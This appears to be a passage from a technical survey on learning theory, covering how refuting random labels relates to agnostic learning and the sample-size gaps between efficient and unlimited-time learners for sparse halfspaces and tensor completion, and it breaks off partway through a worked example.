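The agnostic guarantee holds however the labels were generated. So if some rule in the class errs on only 40% of cases, a learner run with ε = 0.05 returns a predictor with error at most 45%. With 1,600 held-out examples, the measured error has a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points. A cut-off at 47.5% is two standard deviations from both 45% and 50%, so chance fluctuations make the test give the wrong answer only about 2% of the time.

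*Agnostic Learning by Refuting* (Kothari and Livni, 2017) gives the number of examples the test needs in general. Let δ be the correlation that the best rule must reach to count as structure, and let S be the number of examples the learner needs for excess risk δ/4. The test then needs 2S + 128/δ² examples. In the example above, δ is 0.2, so the second term is 3,200, which covers the 1,600 held-out examples and another 1,600 for training.

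The test only compares predictions with labels, so the predictor may be a halfspace, a neural network or a lookup table, as long as the test can evaluate it quickly. The argument therefore covers improper learners. It also needs much less than the full agnostic guarantee. Suppose a learner guarantees only 49% error whenever some rule achieves 1%. With 40,000 held-out examples, a cut-off at 49.5% is again two standard deviations from both 49% and 50%. A lower bound proved this way can therefore rule out even very weak guarantees.

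In applications, the test usually starts from a fixed list of equations and produces independent examples by drawing from it at random with replacement. The same equation may then be drawn twice, and the learner could beat chance even on random labels by reusing the label it saw earlier. Vadhan (2017), in *On Learning versus Refutation*, makes this unlikely by using a list ten times as long as the learner's sample. The final draw, on which the learner is tested, then repeats an earlier one with probability at most 1/10, so the learner is right at most 60% of the time on random labels. It must be right at least two thirds of the time on a list that some rule fits perfectly, so running the test a few times reliably distinguishes the two cases.

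### Rademacher complexity and refutation

For the test to make sense, the class itself must be unable to fit coin tosses. Its Rademacher complexity measures this ability. Draw m points x₁, …, x_m from the input distribution, toss a fair coin for each to get signs σ₁, …, σ_m, and define

R_m(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/m) · Σ σᵢ·h(xᵢ) ].

R_m is the expected correlation between random signs and the rule in H that fits them best. If H contains only "always +1" and "always −1", the best rule predicts the majority sign, and R_m is about 0.8/√m, or 0.08 for 100 points. If H contains every function and the points are distinct, some rule fits any signs perfectly, and R_m is 1. For a finite class, R_m is at most √(2·ln|H|/m). For the 3^100 conjunctions over 100 attributes and 23,000 examples, this bound is about 0.098, so the best conjunction errs on at least 45% of the random signs on average.

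According to the classical theory that Kothari and Livni cite, the number of examples needed to learn with excess risk ε in unlimited time is, up to constant factors, the number at which R_m falls to ε. With unlimited time, one can also test for random labels without a learner, by finding the rule in the class that best fits the given labels and checking whether it fits better than would be expected if they were random. When this search takes too long, a fast refutation algorithm can replace it by certifying that no rule in the class fits the random labels much better than chance.

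Noisy 3-XOR fits this description if each triple of unknowns is a point and each assignment is the rule that maps a triple to the product of its three values. The Rademacher complexity of this class is the expected advantage of the best assignment on random equations. Certifying that it is small therefore takes about d equations without a time limit, but about d^(3/2) with the known polynomial-time certificates. Abascal and colleagues showed that both numbers are enough even for arbitrary triples, which matters because an agnostic learner may face any input distribution.

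Kothari and Livni define the refutation complexity of a class as the smallest number of examples with which some test, running within a given time, can distinguish labels that correlate with the class from random labels, with probability 2/3 in each case. With unlimited time, this reduces to Rademacher complexity. Their "refutation algorithm" is formally a distinguishing algorithm, but its task is harder than detecting one kind of planted instance because it must recognise every label distribution that correlates with the class. Vadhan's definition requires a correct answer, with probability 2/3, on every list that some rule fits. An answer of "random" therefore certifies that no rule fits the list, up to a small chance of error from the algorithm's own coin tosses.

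### Turning a test back into a learner

A test for random labels also yields a learner, although the test outputs a single word rather than a predictor. Kothari and Livni show this with a hybrid argument, which mixes true and random labels in the same list.

Suppose a test uses m = 1,000 examples. It outputs "structure" with probability at least 2/3 on true labels and at most 1/3 on coin tosses. If we replace the true labels with coin tosses one at a time, the probability of "structure" falls by at least 1/3 over the 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by at least 1/3,000. The output therefore depends slightly on whether the label at that position is a true label or a coin toss.

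To predict the label of a new point x, the learner places x at that position, once with label +1 and once with label −1, and fills the other positions with the same mixture of true and random labels. It then chooses the label that makes the output "structure" more likely. This predictor has correlation at least 2/(3m) with the true labels, so for m = 1,000 it is right at least about 50.03% of the time. The learner does not know which position is right, so it tries them all and keeps the predictor that does best on fresh examples.

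Boosting then combines many such weak predictors into a strong one. The agnostic boosting methods of Kalai and Kanade and of Feldman change the labels between rounds but not the distribution of the points, so a test that works for one input distribution yields a learner for that distribution. Vadhan's equivalence concerns labels without noise and relies on Schapire's older boosting method. Because that method changes the distribution of the points, the equivalence needs a test that works on every list of points. In September 2026, Li, Ren and Zhong extended Vadhan's equivalence to agnostic learning over all distributions (*Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator*).

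| | Vadhan | Kothari and Livni | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Some rule produces them all | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| Input distribution | All at once | One at a time | All at once |
| What the test must tell from coin tosses | Lists that some rule fits perfectly | Samples from distributions where some rule has correlation at least δ | Lists on which some rule is right on a share of at least 1/2 + γ |
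| A learner with m examples gives a test with | O(m) | 2m + 128/δ² (m for excess risk δ/4) | O(m/γ³) (m for excess risk γ/3) |
| A test with m examples gives a learner with | A polynomial in m | O(m³/ε²), for excess risk δ + ε | A polynomial in m |

The loss in sample size is much larger from test to learner than from learner to test. Kothari and Livni's informal theorem equates the two sample sizes up to a constant factor, but their proof achieves this only from learner to test. From test to learner, boosting takes on the order of m²/ε² rounds with m examples each, so the total is cubic in m. Li and colleagues allow on the order of m²·log m examples for the weak predictor alone, because recognising an advantage of about 1/m takes about m² examples.

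A lower bound on the number of examples a test needs thus also applies to learners, with almost no loss. Converting a test into a learner keeps the algorithm polynomial, but the learner can need too many examples to be useful. The cubic conversion turns a test that works with n^1.5 examples into a learner that needs about n^4.5. The equivalence therefore determines whether efficient learning is possible at all, but gives little information about the exact size of a sample gap.

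It matters whether the fit must be perfect or only good. Gaussian elimination can determine whether some parity function fits all the examples, but determining whether one fits 90% of them is the distinguishing version of learning parity with noise.

Because the implication holds in both directions, every lower bound for improper agnostic learning is also a lower bound for some refutation problem. Kothari and Livni conclude that proving hardness through random labels is an essentially complete method. They also suggest that refutation algorithms might lead to new learners, because the known algorithms for refuting random formulas use techniques that are unusual in agnostic learning, such as semidefinite programming (a form of convex optimisation).

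Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) describe one such construction in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* and credit it to Hirahara and Nanashima. It relies on the strong assumption that all NP problems are easy on average. Coin-toss labels are incompressible, so describing m of them takes about m bits in addition to the description of the points. If a small circuit produced the labels, a description of the circuit can replace those m bits, which saves space once m is well above the circuit's size. An algorithm that estimates description lengths can therefore test whether labels are random. Under the assumption, a good enough estimate would take only polynomial time, and all polynomial-size circuits would be agnostically learnable over inputs that an efficient procedure can generate. Any proof that a class of small circuits is hard to learn agnostically over such inputs would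 also prove that some NP problem is hard on average, which nobody knows how to derive from P ≠ NP.

### Halfspaces over vectors with three nonzero entries

A small change to the hold-out test produces a sample gap for halfspaces. Each example is a vector with n coordinates, at most three of which are nonzero, and these are +1 or −1. Such data arise when only a few of many possible features are active at once, as with the words in a search query. The VC dimension is n + 1, so on the order of n/ε² examples suffice without a time limit. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz showed in *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors* (2013) that efficient algorithms need more examples, under an assumption about random logical formulas. Earlier examples of such gaps in supervised learning used artificial classes built from cryptographic functions.

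The formulas are in 3CNF, meaning they consist of clauses such as "x2 is false or x3 is true or x6 is true", all of which must hold. A random formula with n variables and 6n clauses almost certainly has no satisfying assignment. Feige conjectured in 2002 that when the number of clauses is a large constant times n, no efficient algorithm can both recognise every formula in which some assignment satisfies nearly all clauses and classify most random formulas as random. A stronger form of the conjecture allows n^(1+μ) clauses, for μ up to 1/2. The best algorithm known in 2013 needed about n^1.5 clauses even for the easier task of distinguishing random formulas from fully satisfiable ones.

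A random assignment satisfies 7/8 of three-condition "or" clauses, so halfspaces cannot directly imitate these clauses and still behave as needed on random labels. Feige showed that the hardness carries over to majority clauses, which hold when at least two of their three conditions are true. A random assignment satisfies half of these. Under the conjecture, it is hard to tell random majority formulas from formulas in which some assignment satisfies nearly three quarters of the clauses.

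Each majority clause becomes a labelled example. We write true as +1 and false as −1. For n = 6, one such clause is "majority of −x2, x3 and x6".

1. Write the clause as the vector (0, −1, 1, 0, 0, 1).
2. Toss a coin b, and multiply the vector by b.
3. Use b as the label. For b = −1 the example is the vector (0, 1, −1, 0, 0, −1) with label −1.

An assignment ψ is a vector of signs, so it defines a halfspace that predicts the sign of ψ·x. This prediction is correct exactly when ψ satisfies the clause. For instance, with x2 = −1, x3 = +1 and x6 = −1, the three conditions have values +1, +1 and −1, so the majority holds. On the encoded vector the sum is −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, which matches the label. The coin toss is needed because every label would otherwise be +1, and a constant predictor would be perfect. With the toss, two opposite clauses can produce the same vector with opposite labels, so in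 a random formula the label is a fair coin toss even given the vector.

Suppose that an efficient learner achieves excess risk 0.01 from a constant times n^(1+μ) examples. Given a formula with at least a hundred times as many clauses, we draw the learner's examples from the list and measure its predictor's error on the whole list. If some assignment satisfies 74% of the clauses, the corresponding halfspace errs on at most 26%, so the learner's predictor errs on at most 27%. If the formula is random, the learner's examples cover at most 1% of the clauses. The predictor's error on the remaining 99% is almost certainly above 49%, so its error on the whole list is above 48%. Checking whether the error is below 3/8 therefore distinguishes the two cases efficiently, which contradicts the conjecture.

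Under the strong conjecture, no efficient learner works with O(n^(1+μ)/ε²) examples for any μ below 1/2. The proof fixes ε at 0.01, so it establishes the power of n but not the dependence on ε. The argument fails for larger samples because a learner whose sample contains most of the clauses can memorize their labels.

Memorisation is efficient here. There are only on the order of n³ possible vectors, so a learner can store the majority label of each, which takes about n³/ε² examples. Daniely and colleagues reduced this to n²·log³n/ε² with a matrix-prediction method of Hazan, Kale and Shalev-Shwartz. At n = 10,000, log³n is about 780, so their method needs roughly thirteen times fewer examples than memorisation if the constants are equal. They conjectured, but did not prove, that about n^1.5/ε² examples are enough, which would match the lower bound. For vectors with at most two nonzero entries,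 their method needs only n·log³n/ε² examples, so there is hardly any gap. The same change occurs in XOR refutation between two and three variables per constraint.

### When some halfspace is almost perfect

With three nonzero entries, memorisation limits the number of examples needed. Daniely (2016), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, removed this limit by using equations with K unknowns, for arbitrarily large K. Suppose that some halfspace errs on at most a fraction η of the examples, where η is any positive constant, such as 1%. If random K-XOR is hard to refute, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error of at most 1/2 − 1/n^c, for any constant c. Sharan (2023), in *Learning with Noise, and Statistical Queries*, restates this as the impossibility of distinguishing coin tosses from labels that some halfspace predicts with 10% error.

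The assumption is that, for some constant c and some noise rate below 1/2, random K-XOR remains hard for every K with n^(c·√K·log K) equations. Known polynomial-time methods need about n^(K/2) equations, which is far more when K is large. Daniely first explains the proof in a simpler version, where there are n^(K/4) equations and a good assignment satisfies 99% of them.

Every equation requires the product of K signed unknowns to be +1. To turn an equation into a labelled example, the reduction first tosses a coin. On heads, it keeps the equation and attaches the label +1. On tails, it flips the sign of one unknown and attaches the label −1. An assignment that satisfied the original equation predicts the label correctly, and in a random instance the labels are fair coin tosses. The reduction then writes each of the K signed unknowns as a block of n coordinates, with +1 or −1 at the unknown's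 position and 0 elsewhere.

A halfspace cannot directly compute a product of K signs from these blocks. Adding a coordinate for every product of K entries would make the correct label a weighted sum, but it would also create about n^K coordinates, far more than the number of equations for which the problem is hard. A learner may need more examples than there are coordinates, so its failure on so few examples would not show that the labels are random.

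Daniely solves this by using only products of at most r = (1/2)·√K·log K entries. The product of K signs depends only on their sum, because the sum determines how many are −1. For K = 100, the product is +1 when the sum is 0, −1 when it is ±2, +1 when it is ±4, and so on. The sum of 100 random signs lies between −22 and 22 about 98% of the time. The sum is always even, so it has 23 possible values in that range, and a polynomial of degree 22 in the sum can equal the product at all of them.

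For a given assignment, the sum of the K signs is a linear function of the block coordinates, with the assignment's values as weights. Substituting this sum into the polynomial gives a weighted sum of products of at most 22 coordinates, and the encoded example contains all these products as its coordinates. A halfspace over the encoded examples therefore computes the right label most of the time. The halfspace's weights depend on the hidden assignment, but the encoding does not, so the reduction can produce the examples without knowing it.

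The 98% figure assumes that the signs behave like random ones, which may not be true of an unusual formula. The reduction therefore first counts how often each small set of signed unknowns occurs together. If the counts differ from those expected in a random formula, it immediately reports that the formula is not random. Otherwise, if K is large enough, the polynomial is wrong on at most 1% of the equations. Including the 1% that the assignment violates, the resulting halfspace has error at most 2%.

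The number of coordinates is now about N = n^(√K·log K), and the number of examples, n^(K/4), equals N raised to the power √K/(4·log K). That exponent grows slowly but without limit. With natural logarithms, it is about 2.7 for K = 10,000 and 18 for K = 1,000,000. If a learner needs any polynomial number of examples, some K provides more than that number. The problem is therefore hard at any polynomial sample size, but the theorem requires the assumption to hold for arbitrarily large K.

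A counting argument then excludes memorisation. Suppose the learner uses at most n^a random bits, including those that select its examples, where n is now the number of coordinates. It then has at most 2^(n^a) possible outputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a fixed predictor beats chance by 1/n^c on a list of n^(2a+2c) coin-toss labels with probability at most exp(−2·n^(2a)). By a union bound, the probability that any of the possible outputs does so is at most 2^(n^a)·exp(−2·n^(2a)), which tends to zero.

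The full proof gets from 2% to an arbitrarily small error by grouping the equations and using the majority of each group. If an assignment satisfies 60% of the equations, it gets the majority right in about 98% of random groups of 101. Larger groups bring this share as close to 100% as required, so the original assumption can allow any fixed noise rate below 1/2.

Earlier results had ruled out only efficient learners that come arbitrarily close to the best halfspace, so a learner with 1.001 times the best error was still possible. Daniely's theorem rules out every constant approximation factor. A stronger assumption, with K growing like a power of log n, also rules out some factors that grow faster than every power of log n. The best efficient algorithms he cites have an approximation factor of about n and beat chance only when the best halfspace errs on at most about (log n)/n of the examples.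 The problem remains hard even when nearly all examples lie well away from the boundary of the best halfspace, a condition that often makes learning easier.

Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, reached the same conclusion without XOR equations. His construction places points in thin, evenly spaced layers perpendicular to a hidden direction, with labels alternating between +1 and −1 from layer to layer. A polynomial in the position along the hidden direction can change sign between layers, and adding products of coordinates as extra coordinates again turns it into a halfspace. If certain problems about short vectors in lattices are hard in the worst case, a fast algorithm that is not given the direction cannot distinguish these points from Gaussian points labeled by coin toss.

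In these constructions, the added products of coordinates give the inputs a special distribution. The theorems therefore do not apply to halfspaces with uniform or Gaussian inputs, where polynomial-time agnostic learning is possible for any fixed ε.

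## Predicting the entries of a tensor: the rates with and without a time limit

The hard halfspace problems depend on specially constructed inputs. Tensor completion has a gap even when every example is a position chosen uniformly at random in a table of numbers. It also has an efficient algorithm with a proven rate, so the rates with and without a time limit can be compared directly.

### The prediction problem

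A tensor of order three is a d × d × d table of numbers T_ijk. Barak and Moitra (2015), in *Noisy Tensor Completion via the Sum-of-Squares Hierarchy*, give the example of a service that predicts how much user i will like activity j at time k. A tensor has rank one if T_ijk = u_i·v_j·w_k for some vectors u, v and w, and is then usually written u ⊗ v ⊗ w. A tensor has rank r if it is a sum of r rank-one tensors and no fewer. For d = 10,000, a rank-one tensor has a trillion entries, but 30,000 numbers determine all of them.

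In agnostic completion, each example consists of a random position and a bounded but otherwise arbitrary label. The learner must predict the label at a new random position nearly as well as the best rank-r tensor does. Let M_ijk be the mean label at position (i, j, k). Under the square loss, the risk of a tensor T is the average of (T_ijk − M_ijk)² over all positions, plus a noise term that does not depend on T. The best rank-r tensor is therefore the one closest to M, which may have any rank. For example, if the labels are ratings that depend on hundreds of factors, the best rank-one tensor predicts them poorly, and a learner compared with rank-one tensors only has to do about as well.

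Algorithms that recover a tensor exactly usually assume incoherence, which means that no small group of entries carries most of the information. A tensor with a single nonzero entry, for example, is not incoherent and cannot be recovered unless the sample includes that entry. Missing that entry hardly matters for prediction, because a mistake at one position out of d³ adds almost nothing to the risk. So Foster and Risteski assume only that labels and entries are bounded.

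### Rates for four methods

For matrices, which have two indices, there is essentially no gap. Koltchinskii, Lounici and Tsybakov showed in 2011 that a polynomial-time method attains excess risk of order rd·log d/n against the best rank-r matrix, and no estimator can do much better.

The simplest approach is to flatten the tensor into a matrix with d rows and d² columns, one column for each pair (j, k). A rank-r tensor becomes a matrix of rank at most r, so the matrix method applies. But flattening treats the d² products v_j·w_k as unrelated numbers, although only 2d numbers determine them, and the resulting rate is about rd²/n. Completing each of the d slices separately is no better, since each slice needs about rd entries, for a total of about rd². The same difficulty arises in 3-XOR, where three unknowns do not divide evenly into two groups.

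Barak and Moitra were the first to improve on d² in the agnostic setting, using a sum-of-squares relaxation. They obtained a slow rate for the absolute loss |T_ijk − Y|. Foster and Risteski obtained a fast rate for the square loss with nearly the same relaxation. The table gives the number of examples each method needs for d = 10,000 and r = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Excess risk | Examples for 0.1 | Examples for 0.01 | Examples for 0.001 |
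|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time | rd/n | 10^5 | 10^6 | 10^7 |
| Sum-of-squares, square loss | r²d^(3/2)/n | 10^7 | 10^8 | 10^9 |
| Sum-of-squares, absolute loss | √(r²d^(3/2)/n) | 10^8 | 10^10 | 10^12 |
| Flattening | rd²/n | 10^9 | 10^10 | 10^11 |

At a target of 0.001, the slow rate requires as many examples as the table has entries. That row is not strictly comparable with the others, because an error of 0.1 at every position gives an absolute loss of 0.1 but a square loss of only 0.01.

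Ignoring logarithms also makes the sum-of-squares method look better than its proven guarantee. Foster and Risteski's theorem contains a factor of log⁶d, which is about 610,000 for d = 10,000, while the guarantee for flattening has a single logarithm. With all other constants set to 1, the sum-of-squares guarantee is better only when d exceeds about 3 × 10^15. The true factor is probably much smaller, since part of it comes from a counting argument that Barak and Moitra kept simple by accepting extra logarithms.

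### The nuclear norm and why it is intractable

Minimising the empirical risk directly over rank-r tensors is difficult because they do not form a convex set. For example, the average of two rank-one tensors usually has rank two. The standard convex substitute for rank is the nuclear norm, which is the smallest possible sum of the absolute weights |λ| when a tensor is written as a sum of terms λ·(u ⊗ v ⊗ w) with unit vectors u, v and w. The tensors with nuclear norm at most τ form a convex ball.

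Barak and Moitra show that, with suitable scaling, the Rademacher complexity of this ball is of order √(d/n), so the number of examples needs to grow only in proportion to d, which is nearly ideal statistically. *Near-optimal sample complexity for convex tensor completion* (2017) proves a similar result for a related norm built from rank-one tensors of signs. Li and Ng (2026), in *Tensor Completion using Subspace Information*, note that nobody knows how to compute that estimator in polynomial time either.

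The obstacle is computational. To work with the ball, an algorithm has to find the rank-one tensor that correlates best with a given table X, which means maximising

Σ X_ijk·x_i·y_j·z_k

over vectors x, y and z of length 1. With two indices instead of three, the maximum is the largest singular value of a matrix, which is quick to compute. With three it is NP-hard. Typical inputs appear to be hard as well. If X holds the right-hand sides of a random 3-XOR system, each at the position of its triple, the maximum gives a bound on how well any assignment can do. Barak and Moitra conclude that a fast way to compute their version of the norm would refute random 3-XOR with about d·log d equations, far below the d^(3/2) that known methods need.

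### The sum-of-squares relaxation

Every tensor in the unit ball of the nuclear norm can be written as T_ijk = E[x_i·y_j·z_k], where the average runs over some distribution of triples of unit vectors. The degree-6 relaxation replaces this distribution with a list of numbers, one for each product of at most six of the 3d coordinates. The number Ẽ[q] plays the part of the average of q, and the definition extends to polynomials by adding up their terms. The list must satisfy three conditions:

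- Ẽ[1] = 1.
- Ẽ[p²] ≥ 0 for every polynomial p of degree at most 3.
- The squared lengths of x, y and z each have value 1 under Ẽ.

The averages of any real distribution meet these conditions, but so do some lists that no distribution could produce. For example, let x1, x2 and x3 each be +1 or −1, and let s be the sum of their three pairwise products. Since s is always 3 or −1, its average cannot be −1.5. Yet a list that gives each pairwise product the value −1/2 and each single variable the value 0 also gives every square of a linear polynomial a nonnegative value. For instance, Ẽ[(x1 + x2 + x3)²] = 3 − 3 = 0. The square of a quadratic polynomial rules this list out, because (1 + s)² equals 4(1 + s) when the variables are ±1, and the list would give it the value 4 × (1 − 1.5) = −2. Raising the degree thus removes false solutions but makes the program larger.

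The condition on squares holds exactly when a certain symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalue, so the whole problem is a semidefinite program.

1. Fix a bound R on the labels and a radius τ.
2. Consider all tensors whose entries lie between −R and R and whose norm under the degree-6 relaxation is at most τ.
3. Among these, find the tensor with the smallest average square loss on the examples.
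4. Predict the label at a new position by reading off the corresponding entry.

Step 3 is a convex problem that takes polynomial time. The resulting tensor need not have low rank, so the learner is improper.

The relaxed ball contains the original one, and the method would fail if it were much larger. Barak and Moitra bound its size with the argument that refutes random 3-XOR by combining equations that share an unknown. Every step remains valid when Ẽ replaces a real average, because the argument relies only on squares being nonnegative. The highest-degree square it uses is that of a product of three coordinates, which has degree 6. The bound therefore covers the whole relaxed ball, whose Rademacher complexity is about √(d^(3/2)/n), compared with √(d/n) for the original ball, so the number of examples grows by a factor of √d.

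The complexity bound limits how much the empirical risk can differ from the true risk anywhere in the ball, which leads to the slow rate. In Barak and Moitra's theorem, the table is a low-rank tensor plus an arbitrary remainder with average absolute value δ. The average error of their estimate is at most 2δ plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. According to Foster and Risteski, the analysis also bounds the excess risk itself by a term of order √(r²d^(3/2)/n).

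### From the slow rate to the fast rate

Let T* be the benchmark tensor, let Δ be the difference between the learner's tensor and T*, and let s be the root-mean-square of Δ over all positions. Foster and Risteski's proof comes down to an inequality of the form

excess risk ≤ a·s − c·s² + a small remainder.

The first term arises because, by chance, the residuals of T* may correlate with Δ more or less in the sample than they do on average, which can mislead the learner. The second term comes from the curvature of the square loss, which penalises large differences.

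If we know only that both tensors lie in the ball, we can bound the chance term by a multiple of 1/√n, however small s is, which gives the slow rate. A bound proportional to s, say a·s, is much better. Because a·s − c·s² is at most a²/(4c), the excess risk is of order a². For example, if a = 0.1 and c = 1, the excess risk is at most 0.0025 plus the remainder. Since a is of order r·√(d^(3/2)/n), the excess risk is of order r²d^(3/2)/n.

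The proof works for misspecified problems because it compares the sample correlation between the residuals and Δ with its expected value, which need not be zero. The curvature term requires more care because the learner observes Δ only at sampled positions. If Δ were concentrated in a few entries, the sample could miss it completely. The bounds on the entries and the norm rule this out, up to the small remainder.

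For the chance term to be proportional to s, the norm of Δ must be at most a moderate multiple of its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Low-rank tensors have this property, but Δ may have high rank because the learner's tensor may. Foster and Risteski prove that if T* has r orthogonal components and the ball's radius is exactly the norm of T*, then the norm of Δ is still at most 68r times its length. In this sense, Δ is "approximately low rank". For comparison, the ratio of norm to length for a table of independent random numbers is at least about d^(3/4), or 1,000 for d = 10,000.

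This is because the ball has a sharp corner at T*. In two dimensions, for example, the points with |x| + |y| ≤ 1 form a diamond with a corner at (1, 0). A step from this corner that changes y by 0.1 leaves the diamond unless it also reduces x by at least 0.1. Movement in the new direction, y, is therefore limited by movement in the old one, x.

For tensors, the old directions are the subspaces spanned by the vectors u, v and w that make up T*. One part of Δ lies within these subspaces along at least two of its three indices. This part splits into four pieces, each with norm at most r times the length of Δ. The subgradient lemma shows that the norm of the rest of Δ is at most 64 times the norm of the piece that lies within the subspaces along all three indices. The norm of Δ is therefore at most 4r + 64r = 68r times its length. A subgradient is a linear function that equals the norm at T*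 and never exceeds it elsewhere, and a norm has many subgradients at a sharp corner. Yuan and Zhang had already described a family of them for the exact nuclear norm. Building on work by Potechin and Steurer on exact completion, Foster and Risteski used a low-degree sum-of-squares proof to establish a similar family for the relaxation.

### Orthogonal benchmarks and a known norm

The fast rate has been proved only for comparison with orthogonal tensors, in which the u vectors are perpendicular to one another, as are the v vectors and the w vectors. This is no restriction when r = 1. It is also no restriction for matrices, because the singular value decomposition writes every matrix in this form. But most tensors of rank two or more have no orthogonal decomposition. In the ratings example, if two components both have only positive weights for the same users, their user vectors cannot be perpendicular.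 Foster and Risteski do not know whether the restriction is necessary. Their proof relies on it because the relaxed norm equals the exact nuclear norm for orthogonal tensors.

The slow-rate theorem has no such condition. It allows any incoherent components, even more than d of them, whereas an orthogonal tensor has at most d. If the weights of the components are random, Barak and Moitra's algorithm can fill in almost all entries almost exactly for r up to nearly d^(3/2).

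The learner must also know the norm of the benchmark in advance. If τ is too small, T* lies outside the ball. If τ is too large, T* lies inside it, where there is no corner, so the bound on Δ fails. Foster and Risteski expect that adding the norm to the loss as a penalty, as is usual for matrices, would solve this problem, but did not prove it. They also leave open whether the factor r² can be improved.

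### When the table really has low rank

In the well-specified case, the label is the entry of a low-rank tensor plus independent noise with mean zero. Xia, Yuan and Zhang (2017), in *Statistically Optimal and Computationally Efficient Low Rank Tensor Completion from Noisy Entries*, give a polynomial-time algorithm that needs no semidefinite program. If the tensor is well conditioned and incoherent, the algorithm's mean squared error is of order rd·log d/n once n exceeds about r·d^(3/2) (for moderate r and up to logarithmic factors). For small r, no estimator can improve on this error by more than a logarithmic factor.

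The algorithm first looks for the directions of the u vectors. For each pair of observations at positions (i, j, k) and (i′, j, k), it adds the product of their labels to entry (i, i′) of a d × d matrix. The leading eigenvectors of this matrix approximate these directions. About n/d observations have a given first index, and each pairs with about n/d² others, so each row of the matrix receives about n²/d³ products. This number reaches 1 at n = d^(3/2), the same threshold as for 3-XOR. The algorithm finds the directions for the other two indices in the same way. It then improves the three sets in turn by power iteration, recomputing one set while holding the other two fixed.

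The gap here therefore depends on the target. With d = 10,000 and r = 1, the algorithm needs about 10^6 examples before its guarantee applies, again ignoring logarithms. For a target of 0.1, this is ten times the statistical minimum of 10^5. For 0.01, the algorithm's requirement equals the minimum of 10^6, and for 0.001 both are 10^7. In the agnostic case, the known efficient method needs a hundred times the minimum at all three targets.

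Foster and Risteski doubt that power iteration can succeed in the fully agnostic setting. Suppose, for example, that the mean table is (1/2)·u ⊗ v ⊗ w plus three patterns. The first pattern is a_i·S_jk, where a is a vector and S a d × d table, and the other two are built in the same way around the second and third index. All the vectors and tables consist of fixed random signs. Any rank-one tensor captures only a share of about 1/d of each pattern, so for large d the best one is close to (1/2)·u ⊗ v ⊗ w. But the first pattern is strong and always proportional to a along the first index, so the leading eigenvector is close to a instead of u. The same happens for the other two indices, so power iteration starts from three directions nearly perpendicular to the right ones. In the well-specified model, the noise is independent across observations and cannot form such patterns.

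### Later work

No polynomial-time algorithm appears to have improved on Foster and Risteski's agnostic rate since 2019. They also showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can replace d^(3/2) with a smaller power of d if a version of noisy 3-XOR is hard. Of the polynomial-time guarantees that Li and Ng listed in September 2026, only Barak and Moitra's allows for a table that does not have low rank. All the listed methods need at least about d^(3/2) uniformly sampled entries when they have no extra information about the table.

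Progress has come within the low-rank model. Liu and Moitra (2020), in *Tensor Completion Made Practical*, call the large semidefinite programs impractical to run and replace them with a method that takes nearly linear time, even when the components are highly correlated. For orthogonal tensors, *A non-backtracking method for long matrix and tensor completion* (2023) removed the logarithmic factors from the number of entries needed for approximate recovery. Li and Ng reduce the number of entries needed from order d^(3/2) to about d when separate data, such as a network of friendships among the users, reveal the approximate subspace for one index. But the dependence on rank rises from r⁴ to r⁸, so for r = 3 their method needs fewer entries only when d exceeds about 6,600, ignoring constants and logarithms.

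*Nonnegative Tensor Completion via Integer Optimization* (Bugg, Chen and Aswani, 2021) gives an agnostic guarantee for nonnegative tensors, using an estimator that is not limited to polynomial time. Its convex set consists of weighted averages of rank-one tensors with entries of zero and one, multiplied by a constant. Finding the corner of this set that best matches a given tensor is NP-hard, but it is an integer linear program, a type of problem that commercial software often solves quickly. For arbitrary bounded labels, the excess risk against the best tensor in the set is of order √(d/n). At this slow rate, reaching an excess risk of 0.01 with d = 10,000 takes about 10^8 examples, as many as the sum-of-squares method needs for rank one.

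In practice, however, the integer program is much easier to run than the degree-6 relaxation. Bugg and colleagues used a laptop to complete tensors with up to 100 million entries. Written out in full, the relaxation requires a matrix with one row for each product of at most three coordinates, which is about 40,000 rows for d = 20 and 4.5 × 10^12 for d = 10,000.

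## How 3-XOR yields the lower bound for tensors, step by step

The best known polynomial-time guarantee for agnostic tensor completion against rank-one tensors is of order d^(3/2)/n, while a learner with unlimited time can achieve d/n. Foster and Risteski show that no polynomial-time learner can lower the exponent 3/2 if noisy 3-XOR is as hard as it appears. Their proof turns 3-XOR equations into tensor entries and then applies the hold-out test for random labels.

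### The conjecture and the theorem

Consider the distinguishing version of noisy 3-XOR with d unknowns, where planted instances have a hidden assignment a and a flip probability η. A repeated triple of unknowns always has the same right-hand side. Foster and Risteski conjecture that for some constant η below 1/4, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell planted instances from random ones when the number of equations is o(d^(3/2)), a vanishing fraction of d^(3/2) as d grows.

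Their theorem then holds for every fixed ε > 0. If the conjecture is true, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee, with probability tending to 1 and for every distribution of the labels, an excess risk of

O(d^(3/2 − ε) / n)

against the best rank-one tensor. This excludes a rate of d^1.49/n, for example. The theorem covers improper learners, so the predictor may be a table of any rank.

### From equations to table entries

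The equation x2·x5·x9 = −1 becomes an example with position (2, 5, 9) and label −1. Because each triple has one fixed right-hand side, we can draw the right-hand sides for all d³ triples in advance and write them into a table Z. The equations are then randomly sampled entries of Z, which is the form of data in tensor completion.

In a planted instance, the hidden assignment also defines a rank-one tensor, a ⊗ a ⊗ a, whose entry at position (i, j, k) is a_i·a_j·a_k. This tensor agrees with Z everywhere except at the flipped positions. For example, with the assignment (+1, −1, −1, +1, −1), the tensor predicts −1 at position (1, 2, 4). If the label there is also −1, the square loss is 0, and if noise has flipped it to +1, the loss is (−1 − 1)² = 4. Since a share η of the positions is flipped, the risk of a ⊗ a ⊗ a is 4η, or 0.4 at η = 0.1.

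In a random instance, suppose the learner predicts the number t at a position whose label it has not seen. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the expected loss is

(1/2)(t − 1)² + (1/2)(t + 1)² = 1 + t².

This is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when the prediction is t = 0. The two cases therefore lead to losses of 0.4 and 1, and a cut-off of 0.7 is halfway between them.

### The test with numbers

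Let d = 10,000 and η = 0.1. Suppose some polynomial-time learner matched the rate possible without a time limit, with excess risk at most d/n.

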